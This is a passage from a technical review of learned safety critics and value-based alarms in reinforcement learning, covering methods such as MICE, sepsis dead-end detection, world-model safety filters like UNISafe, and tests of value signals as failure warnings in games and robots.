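If all ten stored states are at a distance of 0.01, the extra cost is 3.0. At a distance of 0.1 it is 0.95, and at 1 it is 0.1. MICE rescales this extra cost and multiplies it by a weight before adding it to the critic's training target. The weight rises when the critic's estimates are below the costs observed in recent runs and falls when they are above. It also shrinks during training so the critic can converge on the true cost.

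Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs each. MICE broke the cost limit much less than the competing methods and earned similar or higher rewards. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The gap between its estimated and true costs approached zero. For an alarm, this result is more informative than the lower number of violations.

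The extra cost helped because it was specific to certain states. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15, the agent earned less reward, and it committed more violations with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the estimates of safe and dangerous states alike, so it does little to distinguish them.

MICE's memory holds unsafe states from the latest policy, whereas the danger buffer of the intrinsic fear method can keep every catastrophe. This keeps MICE's memory relevant to the agent's current behavior, but if the agent behaves safely for a while, the memory may retain little about older dangers. MICE also depends on an accurate cost signal from the environment, and Gao and colleagues note that real signals may be noisy.

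### Dead-ends in intensive care

Pat records contain examples of harm that has already happened, so nobody has to cause it to collect data. Fatemi and colleagues used the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, of whom 1,881 died. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, each with 44 measurements and 25 possible treatments. The treatments combined five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

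One value function estimates the lowest achievable chance of death. A second receives +1 when a patient recovers and estimates the highest achievable chance of recovery. If both were exact, the two chances would always add up to 1, because every stay ends in death or recovery, so the second network mainly serves as a check on the first. It is a weak check against overestimation, which makes the chance of death look too low and the chance of recovery too high. The two networks can therefore agree while both understate the danger.

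Fatemi and colleagues raised a red flag when a patient's estimated chance of death was above 25% and estimated chance of recovery was below 75%. The thresholds for a yellow flag were 15% and 85%. They judged a patient's state by the median estimate over the 25 treatments instead of the best one, because the best one might be an extrapolation error. A red flag means that a typical treatment looks risky, but it does not prove that every treatment would fail. In a small artificial maze, where they knew the true dead-ends, a threshold of 70% separated most dead-ends from other states. The much lower threshold for patients suggests that the networks' outputs were not calibrated probabilities of an unavoidable death.

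The table shows how often red flags occurred among the 282 patients who died and the 2,660 who survived in the test data.

| Red flag | Patients who died | Patients who survived |
|---|---|---|
| On the patient's state, 48 hours before the end | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| On the treatment given, 24 hours before the end | over 12% | 0.6% |
| On the patient's state, for more than 8 hours | 32.6% | 0.5% |

Only 5% of the patients who died had a red flag throughout their last 24 hours, and 13.9% had one throughout their last 8. The alarm gave early warning of few of the deaths, but it rarely stayed on for long in patients who survived. Based on the last row, about 92 patients who died and 13 who survived had a red flag for more than eight hours, so nearly 90% of the patients with a flag that long died.

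A first flag was much less reliable. Fatemi and colleagues examined 151 patients whose records covered at least 24 hours before their first red or yellow flag and 16 hours after it. 77 survived and 74 died. The two groups' value estimates were similar before the flag and diverged only afterwards. An overseer who waits to see whether a flag persists will therefore have far fewer false alarms, but will lose hours in which treatment might have helped. The estimates had started to fall 4 to 8 hours before the flag, so an alarm triggered by the rate of decline might recover some of this time, probably with more false alarms.

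In the same analysis, the treatments patients received had lower estimated values than the best five of the 25 available. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that better treatments were available. But doctors were also sharply increasing fluids and vasopressors at this point, presumably because the patients were getting worse. A critic trained on such records can assign a treatment a low value because the patients who received it were already very sick, even if the treatment didn't harm them. These patients never received the alternative treatments, so the records don't show whether those would have worked better. Fatemi and colleagues leave the problem of separating the effects of treatments from patients' outcomes to future work.

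For the same reason, the records cannot confirm that any patient was in a true dead-end. The data count the last entry for a patient who died as the death, but some of these entries mark when a patient asked to stop treatment or staff disconnected life support. If doctors used the flags to decide when to stop treatment, their decisions could cause the predicted deaths. Fatemi and colleagues say nobody should use the method in isolation to exclude patients from treatment.

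They also had not tested the method on data from another hospital or asked clinicians to review its advice. They expect some extrapolation error to remain because they trained both networks with ordinary Q-learning on a fixed dataset.

### Where the examples of harm come from

Few fields have records like these. A harm critic usually needs examples of the events it is meant to prevent, so without such records the designers must decide whose accidents will provide them.

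SQRL pre-trains its critic in a simulator or another setting where failures do little harm. The critic can still work if the real task differs slightly from that setting. In one version of the walking task, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of the robot's feet after pre-training, and the method still worked.

Recovery RL pre-trains its critic and recovery policy on deliberate demonstrations of dangerous behaviour. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a robot had to pull one block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random movements that were likely to topple something. The method performed much worse without this pre-training. Its performance fell far less when the critic and recovery policy stopped learning after pre-training,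 so most of the useful knowledge about danger came from the demonstrations. On the block task, as few as 1,000 recorded steps were enough, compared with the 20,000 used in the main experiments.

Thananjeyan and colleagues advise that the examples should show many different ways to fail. People can demonstrate only the failures they think of, and only where failing does little harm, as when a block is toppled. A hospital could not deliberately harm patients to collect examples.

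Human labels can make harm easier to recognise. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) studied robots that get stuck, for example by pushing an object off a table. Once a robot enters an irreversible state, meaning one from which it cannot recover on its own, all later states are irreversible too, so a person can find the turning point by binary search. The person labels the middle state of the run, then the middle state of the half that contains the turning point, and so on. For a run of 20,000 steps, about 15 human labels are enough to infer the rest.

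Xie and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels, and the robot asked for help when the predicted chance that its state was reversible fell below 50%. On difficult object-handling tasks, it needed about 100 interventions in 3 million steps, while earlier methods needed up to 15 times as many. The classifier detects that the robot is already stuck, so the robot asks for help too late to prevent the mistake. To make the robot avoid such states, they also assigned the lowest possible value to every action that leads to one, and training spreads these low values to earlier states.

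Binary search works only for permanent harm. On the wet floor, the robot passes from safety into danger and back, so a person who found it safe halfway through the run would wrongly label the whole first half as safe.

Another response is to make the agent itself more careful. *SHAPO* (2026) notes that an agent early in training inevitably visits states it knows little about. It applies pessimism to the policy updates instead of the critic, and reports fewer failures during training. This helps the agent but does not give an overseer a better estimate of the danger.

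### Critics that forbid too much

Raising every estimate of harm can also make an agent worse at its task. The hand trained with SQRL dropped the cube less often partly because it was overly cautious about turning it.

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) argues that conservative safety critics often overestimate costs and shrink the differences between them. Suppose three steps have true costs of 0, 2 and 20, and a critic estimates 18, 19 and 21. The order is right, but an error of 2 could change it, and a policy that learns from the differences gets little guidance. An alarm threshold that separates the third step from the others would have to fall in the narrow gap between 19 and 21.

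Their remedy, the uncertain safety critic, adds caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by how much a small change to a training example would shift the critic's weights. A state-action pair gets a larger penalty when this shift would be large, and the penalty doubles if the predicted cost is above average.

The table shows the average reward and cost per episode on six simulated tasks, with the cost limit in brackets.

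| Task | No safety critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
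| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The uncertain critic earned the highest reward on four of the six tasks, but the evidence that it is safer is weaker. Bethell and colleagues report that it reduced violations by about 40%. This figure comes from CarButton1 and compares it with the agent that had no safety critic. Both of the other critics had lower costs on that task. The uncertain critic stayed within the limit only on CarGoal1 and FetchReach, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between episodes.

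The results do not fit the complaint about conservative critics very well either. The conservative critic earned more reward than the ordinary one on four of the six tasks and also had higher costs on four, so it was often less restrictive, even though it was meant to be more careful.

Comparing the critics' cost maps with the true hazards in CarGoal2 is more relevant to alarms. The conservative critic had the largest error in the slope of the estimated cost, at 1.95, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 0.10 for the uncertain one. This supports the claim that the conservative critic gives a policy poor guidance on which way to move. But it had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe places, at 0.04, compared with 0.08 for the uncertain critic and 0.09 for the ordinary one. An alarm depends more on this contrast than on the slope, so a critic that guides a policy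 poorly might still be adequate for warning of danger.

The uncertain critic also has a step that could make a dangerous state look safe. After each update, it moves the estimated costs of the most uncertain examples towards those of nearby examples with low uncertainty. Without this step, costs were higher on all six tasks. But the step assumes that cost changes smoothly from place to place. If the robot has safely used the floor on both sides of an open hatch but has never reached the hatch, the interpolated cost of stepping there will be low.

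## Safety values learned inside a world model

A robot could learn about harm without causing any by practising in a model of its surroundings. Engineers can write good simulators of driving or walking, but rarely of spilled liquid or toppling blocks. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict such events from recordings. The world model in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) has three parts. An encoder compresses camera images and joint positions into a list of numbers, the latent state. A dynamics network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the robot's action. A classifier, trained on labelled recordings, outputs a margin that is positive for safe states and negative for failures.

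Feeding each prediction back into the dynamics network produces a long imagined run, and a critic can train on thousands of these runs. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) used them to build a safety filter that works directly from camera images.

### The closest approach to failure

The critic in this filter predicts how close the robot will come to failing if it acts as safely as it can from now on. This number is the reachability value:

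V(z) = the lowest future margin under the safest policy from z

Suppose the margin is the delivery robot's distance from the edge of the stairwell, and becomes negative once the robot is over the edge. If the robot is rolling towards the stairs from 2 metres away and full braking would stop it 0.5 metres from the edge, V is 0.5. If it is 1 metre away and would slide 0.3 metres past the edge even under full braking, the margin is still 1 but V is −0.3. A negative V marks a dead end, provided the model is right. Later deliveries cannot offset the fall, because V is the lowest margin rather than a sum.

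The closest approach happens either now or later, which gives the Bellman equation

V(z) = min{ l(z), max V(z′) }

where l is the margin, z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum runs over the robot's actions. Training uses a discounted version:

V(z) = (1 − γ)·l(z) + γ·min{ l(z), max V(z′) }

The discount factor again limits how early a warning can come. If the margin is 1 in safe states and −1 in failures, this equation gives V = 1 − 2γᵏ at k steps before an unavoidable failure. At γ = 0.85, the value is negative only in the last four steps before the failure. Seo and colleagues raise γ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training for robot arms. At 0.9999, the equation gives a negative value almost 7,000 steps ahead.

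The filter checks each action that the robot's ordinary policy proposes. If the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a fallback policy, trained to keep V as high as possible, takes over.

This value can still be high when failure is possible but unlikely, because training averages over the next states the model predicts. On the wet floor, where the robot falls one time in twenty, the average is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9, and the filter lets the robot cross. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) replaced the average with the worst plausible next state. A second network searches for predictions that lower the value but stay close to the original prediction and resemble states in the data. In tests on a simulated car subject to random sideways and forward pushes, the ordinary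 filter missed 34% of the states from which the worst pushes would make failure unavoidable. Their filter missed 7%, but the false positive rate rose from 0% to 2.3%. On a real robot arm, the failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

### Imagined escapes from unseen hazards

Averaging is a problem even when the world model is accurate. A more basic problem arises when the recordings contain no example of a hazard. In an example from Seo and colleagues, a toy car must avoid two areas, one of which no car enters in the recordings. When they had the world model predict a drive into that area, the predicted car suddenly reappeared in a safe place. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving in is harmless. The maximum in the Bellman equation then spreads this error to earlier states, as it did with the untried shortcut.

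Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, define hallucination as output that looks plausible but does not match reality. They trace it to the encoder, the dynamics network or the decoder, which turns latent states back into images. A decoder error can mislead a person viewing the images, but the safety critic reads the latent state directly, so only encoder and dynamics errors affect it.

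When a world model wrongly predicts an escape from danger, a detector of unfamiliar states can easily miss the error because the predicted state is familiar. Seo and colleagues tested this with a toy car, using training data that contained no failures. The resulting safety value recognised 56% of the unsafe states when the detector used only the predicted state, and 87% when it used the combination of state and action.

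### Treating the unfamiliar as a failure

Their own method, UNISafe, measures how much an ensemble disagrees about each predicted step. Five small networks (ten for the toy car) each predict a bell curve for the next latent state. The uncertainty score is the entropy, or spread, of the five curves combined minus their average individual entropy. If all five predict the same wide curve, the score is zero, because they agree that the outcome is random. If they predict narrow curves in different places, it is high. UNISafe then changes the margin to

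new margin = min{ l(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where u is the score, ε a threshold and κ a positive constant. Any imagined step with a score above ε therefore counts as a failure. The critic trains on this margin, so the value also falls in the familiar states that lead to an unfamiliar one, and the fallback policy learns to turn back in time.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction. For each of 100 held-out runs of the block task described below, they found the score that 95% of the steps stayed below. The threshold is the 96th smallest of these 100 scores. With probability at least 95%, a new run of the same kind will have at least 95% of its steps below the threshold. This limits how often the detector flags familiar steps as unfamiliar. It doesn't limit how often the detector misses dangers, since nobody has examples of unknown dangers to calibrate on.

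On the toy car task, with no failures in the training data, UNISafe recognised 95% of unsafe states and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. The test favoured UNISafe because the area missing from the data was the dangerous one. In another version, the unfamiliar region beyond the edge of the map was safe, and Seo and colleagues used the car's true position to switch the penalty off there so that the filter wouldn't become too cautious. A robot in a new building would have no such information about which unfamiliar places are safe.

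The benefit also depends on how many failures the data contain. Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 runs by an expert driver who never got into danger, then added runs of random driving. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states.

| Random runs added | Share of data showing failures | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
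|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

The ordinary safety value was no better than guessing when the data contained no failures. With 500 random runs, the uncertainty score no longer made a difference.

### Caution in the wrong places

In the harder block task, a simulated arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained each filter on recorded runs and tested it from 1,000 starting positions. The filters included conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data, and COMBO, which applies the same penalty to imagined steps.

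| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| CQL | 63% | 33% | 4% | 2% |
| COMBO | 47% | 41% | 12% | 55% |
| World model, no uncertainty score | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, chance and ignorance not separated | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

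COMBO overrode more than half of the arm's actions, yet the arm failed as often as with no filter. Either it intervened at the wrong moments, or its fallback actions were no safer than the ones they replaced. Seo and colleagues explain that a conservative penalty biases the values, so zero no longer separates safe states from unsafe ones. They tried to compensate by choosing a new threshold on separate data. A new threshold can correct a uniform shift in the values, but not a penalty that applies to harmless unusual actions as well as dangerous ones.

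The comparison with CQL is harder to interpret because that filter also learned without imagined runs. COMBO did use the world model, so its result is better evidence that general caution cannot replace identifying the hazard. Neither result shows that these methods are bad at what they were designed to do, which is to choose high-reward actions from fixed data.

UNISafe cut failures by 21 percentage points, while successes rose by 14 points and timeouts by 7. When the filter supervised a policy trained by imitation, most of the avoided failures became timeouts. Failures fell from 44% to 15%, but timeouts rose from 4% to 28% and successes only from 52% to 57%. Without an uncertainty score, the filter raised that policy's failures from 44% to 51%. An overconfident value estimate can therefore cause harm by triggering an unsafe fallback action.

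Seo and colleagues also replayed 50 recordings in which a real arm had knocked over a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe, compared with 82% with the filter that did not account for uncertainty. Because the test included only failed runs, it does not measure how often UNISafe would interrupt a run that was going well.

### Disagreement that fades during an imagined run

UNISafe relies on its ensemble to disagree when a prediction goes wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested how well disagreement tracks the error over a long imagined run. They trained world models of the same general type as UNISafe's on four simulated movement tasks and generated runs of 50 steps. They then carried out the same actions in the simulator and compared the robot's body positions with those in the imagined runs.

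The position error grew as the imagined runs went on. In runs that began in unfamiliar states, disagreement among the networks started high but soon fell to the level of runs that began in familiar ones. The world model also predicted more reward than the simulator gave. Two-dimensional plots of the latent states suggest that imagined runs drift towards regions with plenty of data, where the networks agree and the recorded behaviour was mostly successful. Berger and colleagues caution that the plots are qualitative evidence. They did not study safety values, but a model that overestimates reward in imagined runs could plausibly overestimate safety in them too.

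The reachability value gives UNISafe some protection because it keeps the lowest margin of the run. If disagreement exceeds the threshold at a single step, the run counts as a failure, even if disagreement falls afterwards. But if disagreement at the first unfamiliar step is just below the threshold, later steps are unlikely to reveal the mistake.

### Checking the critic against itself

A different approach is to watch for errors while the robot is working. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, criticise UNISafe for keeping robots out of unseen places that may be safe. Their filter, ACoFi, lets the robot enter and becomes more cautious if the critic proves too optimistic. After each step, it computes

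score = max{ Q(z, a) − R, 0 }

Here Q(z, a) is the safety value of the action before the robot took it, and R is the bootstrapped target, which uses the critic's value for the state the robot then reached. A positive score means the critic's estimate fell after the action.

ACoFi adds a high quantile of past scores to the value an action must reach. Ordinary conformal prediction cannot justify that quantile, because successive steps of one run are not exchangeable. ACoFi uses adaptive conformal inference, which corrects the quantile as it goes:

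new α = old α + λ·(target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the latest score exceeded the quantile and 0 otherwise, and the next quantile is at level 1 − α. With a target rate of 20% and λ = 0.05, each error lowers α by 0.04 and each step without an error raises it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is an error. If α starts at 20%, the error rate after T steps differs from the target by at most 17/T, which allows up to 37% errors over 100 steps and 21.7% over 1,000. This bound holds however the surroundings change.

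This guarantee counts the critic's mispredictions as errors, and a misprediction need not mean danger for the robot. The tests also relied on the critic, counting a state as unsafe when its learned value was too low. A simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles spent 140 of 1,000 steps in such states with a fixed-threshold filter and between 20 and 54 with ACoFi, depending on the target rate. This doesn't establish that the car hit fewer obstacles with ACoFi. With either filter, the car also reached only about one goal per run, compared with six without a filter.

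In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) constructed a case in which both kinds of check fail. They trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car and then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. The car also crashed under ACoFi, whose score was zero for several steps after the car entered the zone because the critic estimated that the car was getting safer.

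For example, suppose the delivery robot needs 1 metre to stop at its normal speed, and its critic has learned to output 1 when the robot is at least that far from the stairs and −1 when it is closer. A new ramp makes the robot roll 1.5 times as fast. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so it now needs 2.25 metres. When the robot is 2 metres from the stairs, it can no longer avoid falling, but the critic still outputs 1. A step later, the robot is closer but still at least 1 metre away, so the critic outputs 1 again and the score is 1 − 1 = 0.

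Both numbers in the subtraction come from a critic that assumes normal speed, so their shared error cancels out. The networks in the ensemble also learned from runs at normal speed, and they all predict that the robot will move 10 centimetres. Estimates can therefore be consistent with one another and still all be wrong.

### Checking predictions against observations

The robot in fact moves 15 centimetres per step, and its camera can show that. Cao and Bansal's filter therefore compares the latent state that the model predicted with the one that the encoder computes from the next observation:

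prediction error = distance between predicted and observed latent state

When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply. The filter uses adaptive conformal inference to turn recent errors into a radius around the next predicted state. It searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety value and uses that value to decide whether to intervene. In the slippery zone, the lowered value triggered the fallback policy early enough for the car to steer clear.

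Noticing an error is easier than knowing how far to lower the value. On the ramp, the position is off by 5 centimetres per step, while the stopping distance is off by 1.25 metres. If latent distances matched physical ones, a search radius of 5 centimetres would reach the critic's danger zone only 5 centimetres early, far too late to stop. The search can help only if the critic gives a low value to some state close to the predicted one. It worked for the car, but it may not work for another robot.

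The filter also learns only from what the robot has already done. If the brakes had worn out and the ramp were not there, the robot would move exactly as predicted until it tried to brake. Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. They prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the search radius. With the settings for their real robot, there is at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus the 17/T allowance for short runs.

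They also tested the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under ordinary conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then created mismatches by changing the length of the model's time steps or delaying the camera images. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but the arm often didn't finish the task. UNISafe kept classifying its situation as unfamiliar, so the fallback policy kept taking over and the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate. It had more failures than UNISafe but far fewer than ACoFi or the filter without uncertainty.

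Which result is better depends on how bad a broken vase is compared with an unfinished job. Cao and Bansal point out that a stalled arm can try again. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished when conditions changed, partly because the arm's ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an interruption.

They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful recordings on a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They ran each recording with each of four filters under three conditions, for 480 runs in total. All four filters rescued many of the failed recordings under ordinary conditions. When the arm suddenly jerked the dustpan, UNISafe and the new filter still rescued many, but the other two rescued few. UNISafe did well here because its ensemble can detect unfamiliar actions such as the jerk.

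In the third condition, the model received camera images delayed by ten steps, or about two-thirds of a second. The best of the older filters rescued only half as many recordings as the new one. The delayed images looked normal, and in the run that Cao and Bansal examined closely, the ensemble's disagreement stayed below its threshold. The prediction error was high throughout that run because the images did not match the arm's recent actions. Each filter had only 20 chances to rescue a recording in each condition, so small differences mean little. The replays also used a fixed list of actions, so they could not reproduce the stalling that hurt UNISafe's performance in the simulation.

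### Hazards that the encoder drops

Comparing predictions with observations works only if the latent state represents the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, using a planner that steers a ball through a maze. A block sits at a random place in the maze, visible to the camera. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other.

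A filter that read the world model's latent state made the same decision for both scenes of every pair, refusing the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in the other 116. The world model's encoder had learned to keep whatever helped predict the next latent state, and that did not include the block. The table compares this filter with one that had its own encoder, trained only on safety labels. Mootz and colleagues used conformal prediction to set both filters' thresholds so that about 2% of dangerous actions would get through.

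| | World model's encoder | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, block collisions only | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 16% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 86% |

Both filters met the 2% target, but the first did so by refusing many safe actions, near walls and elsewhere, and still let through 15% of the actions that would hit the block. A filter can therefore meet a bound on its average miss rate even if it cannot detect a particular hazard at all. Adding safety labels to the world model's own training helped little, since that version distinguished only 10% of the pairs.

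Cao and Bansal's prediction error can fail in the same way. If neither the predicted nor the observed latent state encodes the block, the two can match perfectly while the ball rolls towards the block. A separate safety encoder can restore the missing information, but it learns what to keep from labelled collisions, so someone must again supply examples of the harm.

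## Tests of value signals as failure alarms

A critic's average accuracy doesn't show whether it flags the failures that matter. To test that, researchers have to let agents fail and check how their value estimates changed beforehand. They have done this in video games and, more recently, with robots.

### Five agents in CoinRun

OATML (2019), a machine learning group at the University of Oxford, studied whether agents that have learned about a danger in some places recognise it in new ones. The group first trained nine DQN networks on a limited number of maps of a small grid world containing lava. The agent chose actions using the average of the networks' action values. In one position, a single network gave the step into the lava the highest value, but the average favoured a different action. Averaging reduced deaths on new maps, and so did a separate classifier that blocked any action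 with a predicted chance of catastrophe above 50%.

The group ran a harder test in CoinRun, a platform game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. They trained five agents with PPO, a common actor-critic method, and tested them on unseen levels, where some jumped into lava. Averaging did not significantly reduce deaths this time. The researchers suspect that the averaged agent's choices are inconsistent from one step to the next, which matters because the character has momentum.

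They then used the five value estimates as an alarm. Its score combined the mean of the estimates with their standard deviation, which measures disagreement, so they could compare it with an alarm that used only the mean. They collected one run on each of 1,000 unseen levels and tried to predict whether the character would die on the next step or within the next ten. They tested agents trained on 10 levels and agents trained on 200.

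Disagreement clearly improved predictions of death on the next step for the agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less with predicting death within ten steps, and less for agents trained on 200 levels. With or without it, death on the next step was much easier to predict than death within ten steps.

Predicting death one step ahead is easy but of little use. A jump takes about five steps to land in the lava, and the character cannot change course in mid-air, so the warning comes about four steps too late. The ten-step window includes moments before take-off, but about half of the steps it counts as dangerous come after it. Suppose an alarm detects every character already falling towards lava but is no better than guessing before the jump. Its AUC over ten steps would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although it never gives a warning in time.

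The weaker effect after 200 levels makes sense if disagreement reflects a lack of experience. Agents with more training have fewer unfamiliar situations to disagree about, and some of their remaining deaths may come from mistakes that all five share.

### Gaps between action values

Another approach measures how much the choice of action matters. To help attackers disturb an agent when a bad action does the most damage, Lin and colleagues (2017) subtract the probability of the policy's least likely action from that of its most likely one. The critical-states method of Huang and colleagues (2018) can use the highest action value minus the average.

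Grushin and colleagues object that researchers had usually tested such measures only at the moments with the largest gaps. These tests reveal false alarms but not missed dangers, because they leave out the moments with small gaps. Grushin and colleagues instead compare the gap with true criticality, which is how much return the agent loses on average if its next n actions are random.

The researchers replayed each moment until they could estimate the average loss to within 0.2 points of reward with 95% confidence. They stopped each replay once discounting had made later rewards negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping after about 460 steps keeps the expected error near 1% if the losses are spread evenly over time.

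They did this for one moment in each of 1,000 games, with between 1 and 32 random actions. They picked half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of gaps. The gap was only weakly related to true criticality. In Beamrider, many moments with the largest gaps had a true criticality of about zero. In Pong, one agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of some situations.

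Safety margins allow for this weakness. Grushin and colleagues found the loss that 95% of moments stayed below for each size of gap and number of random actions. Suppose that at a gap of 3, this loss is 0.3 after two random actions, 0.8 after four and 2 after eight. An overseer who tolerates a loss of 1 then has a safety margin of four actions. When they checked these limits on 200 held-back moments, the loss stayed within them in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. But a poor measure makes the margins small everywhere, so that safe situations look unsafe.

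The researchers then looked at what happened before the agents lost their ship in Beamrider. They tested APE-X, a relative of DQN that estimates a value for each action, and A3C, which learns a policy directly. The table shows the average safety margin, measured in random actions, for a tolerated loss of 0.5.

| Moment | APE-X | A3C |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps before the loss | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 2 steps before | 0.50 | 1.00 |
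| 1 step before | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Average over the whole game | 0.97 | 3.09 |

Four steps before a loss, the APE-X agent's margin was no smaller than usual, while the A3C agent's was already far below its average. The pattern was the same with a tolerated loss of 1.

In Beamrider, 47% of the A3C agent's losses fell within the smallest 5% of margins, compared with 22% for APE-X. Both figures use the margin just before the ship was destroyed, when an overseer may no longer be able to save it. Grushin and colleagues did not repeat the test in Pong because their agents rarely lost a point.

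The 47% also doesn't directly measure how well value estimates work as alarms, because the A3C agent has no separate value for each action. The researchers used the logarithms of its action probabilities instead. Only the 22% comes from an alarm based on a gap between action values. That is still more than four times the 5% that a random alarm would catch, and a different value-learning agent might do better.

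Neither percentage shows how many alarms would be false. If an agent loses its ship once in 1,000 steps, an alarm triggered by the largest 5% of gaps goes off about 50 times for each loss, and fewer than 1 in 100 of these alarms come right before the loss. Some of the others might still mark moments that deserve attention.

A more basic limitation is that true criticality measures how much return an agent would lose by acting randomly, whereas a trained agent fails through actions it has wrongly learned to prefer. Suppose the delivery robot is about to step off the top stair because it overrates that move, and that its three other moves would each return 20. Its chosen move returns −100, while a random move returns 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 100 = −10 on average. True criticality is therefore −100 − (−10) = −90, an extremely low score even though the robot is about to fall.

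Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this problem in *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that the gap can still be large before such a mistake, because the agent has learned from similar situations in which its preferred action was right and the others turned out badly. The smaller margins before losses in Beamrider support this. Grushin and colleagues considered measuring the loss against the best possible policy instead, but someone would first have to find that policy. They also rejected replacing random actions with the ones the agent rates worst, because the agent's policy may not reflect its own failings.

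A test with simulated driving found little benefit from action values. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* describes a search program that controlled the eight cars nearest to a DQN-driven car on a three-lane highway and tried to cause collisions. The researchers rewarded the program for reaching moments where the highest action value was far above the average. In the crashes it found, the share of moments that broke formal safe-driving rules was only slightly higher than with a simple reward based on the distance to the car ahead. A reward that used a classifier trained on human judgements of danger did better, raising the median share from 21% to 32% in one set-up.

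The paper gives an example of how the gap can be misleading. A car follows another at a safe distance, with more cars on its left and right. Changing lanes or accelerating would cause a crash, so keeping its speed is much better than any other action, and the gap is large. Yet the car is in no danger as long as it keeps its speed. An overseer might reasonably want to watch such moments closely, but an alarm at every one would soon become a nuisance.

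### Robots that learned by imitation

Many current robots have no critic. They learn by copying recorded demonstrations, often with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers who want a value estimate must train one separately.

In *Asking for Help*, Gokmen, Ho and Khansari (2023) trained a value function together with an imitation policy for opening latched doors, and used the value function to predict failures. In more than 2,000 runs on real robots, it identified 81% of the failures, and 86% of its alarms were correct. It did about ten percentage points better than a simple failure classifier. This is direct evidence that a value function can be a useful alarm, although the study covers only one task.

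A newer method predicts how much of the task remains, which is closely related to value. If a robot loses one point for every step until it finishes, its undiscounted return is minus the number of steps left. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, trained a linear function of a VLA's internal activations on successful demonstrations only. Its target falls from 1 at the start of a run to 0 at the end. The alarm compares the estimate with the clock:

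score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/average length of a successful run)

Suppose successful runs take 100 steps on average. At step 60, the robot should have 0.4 of the task left. If the estimate is 0.8, the score is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, and the robot has fallen behind.

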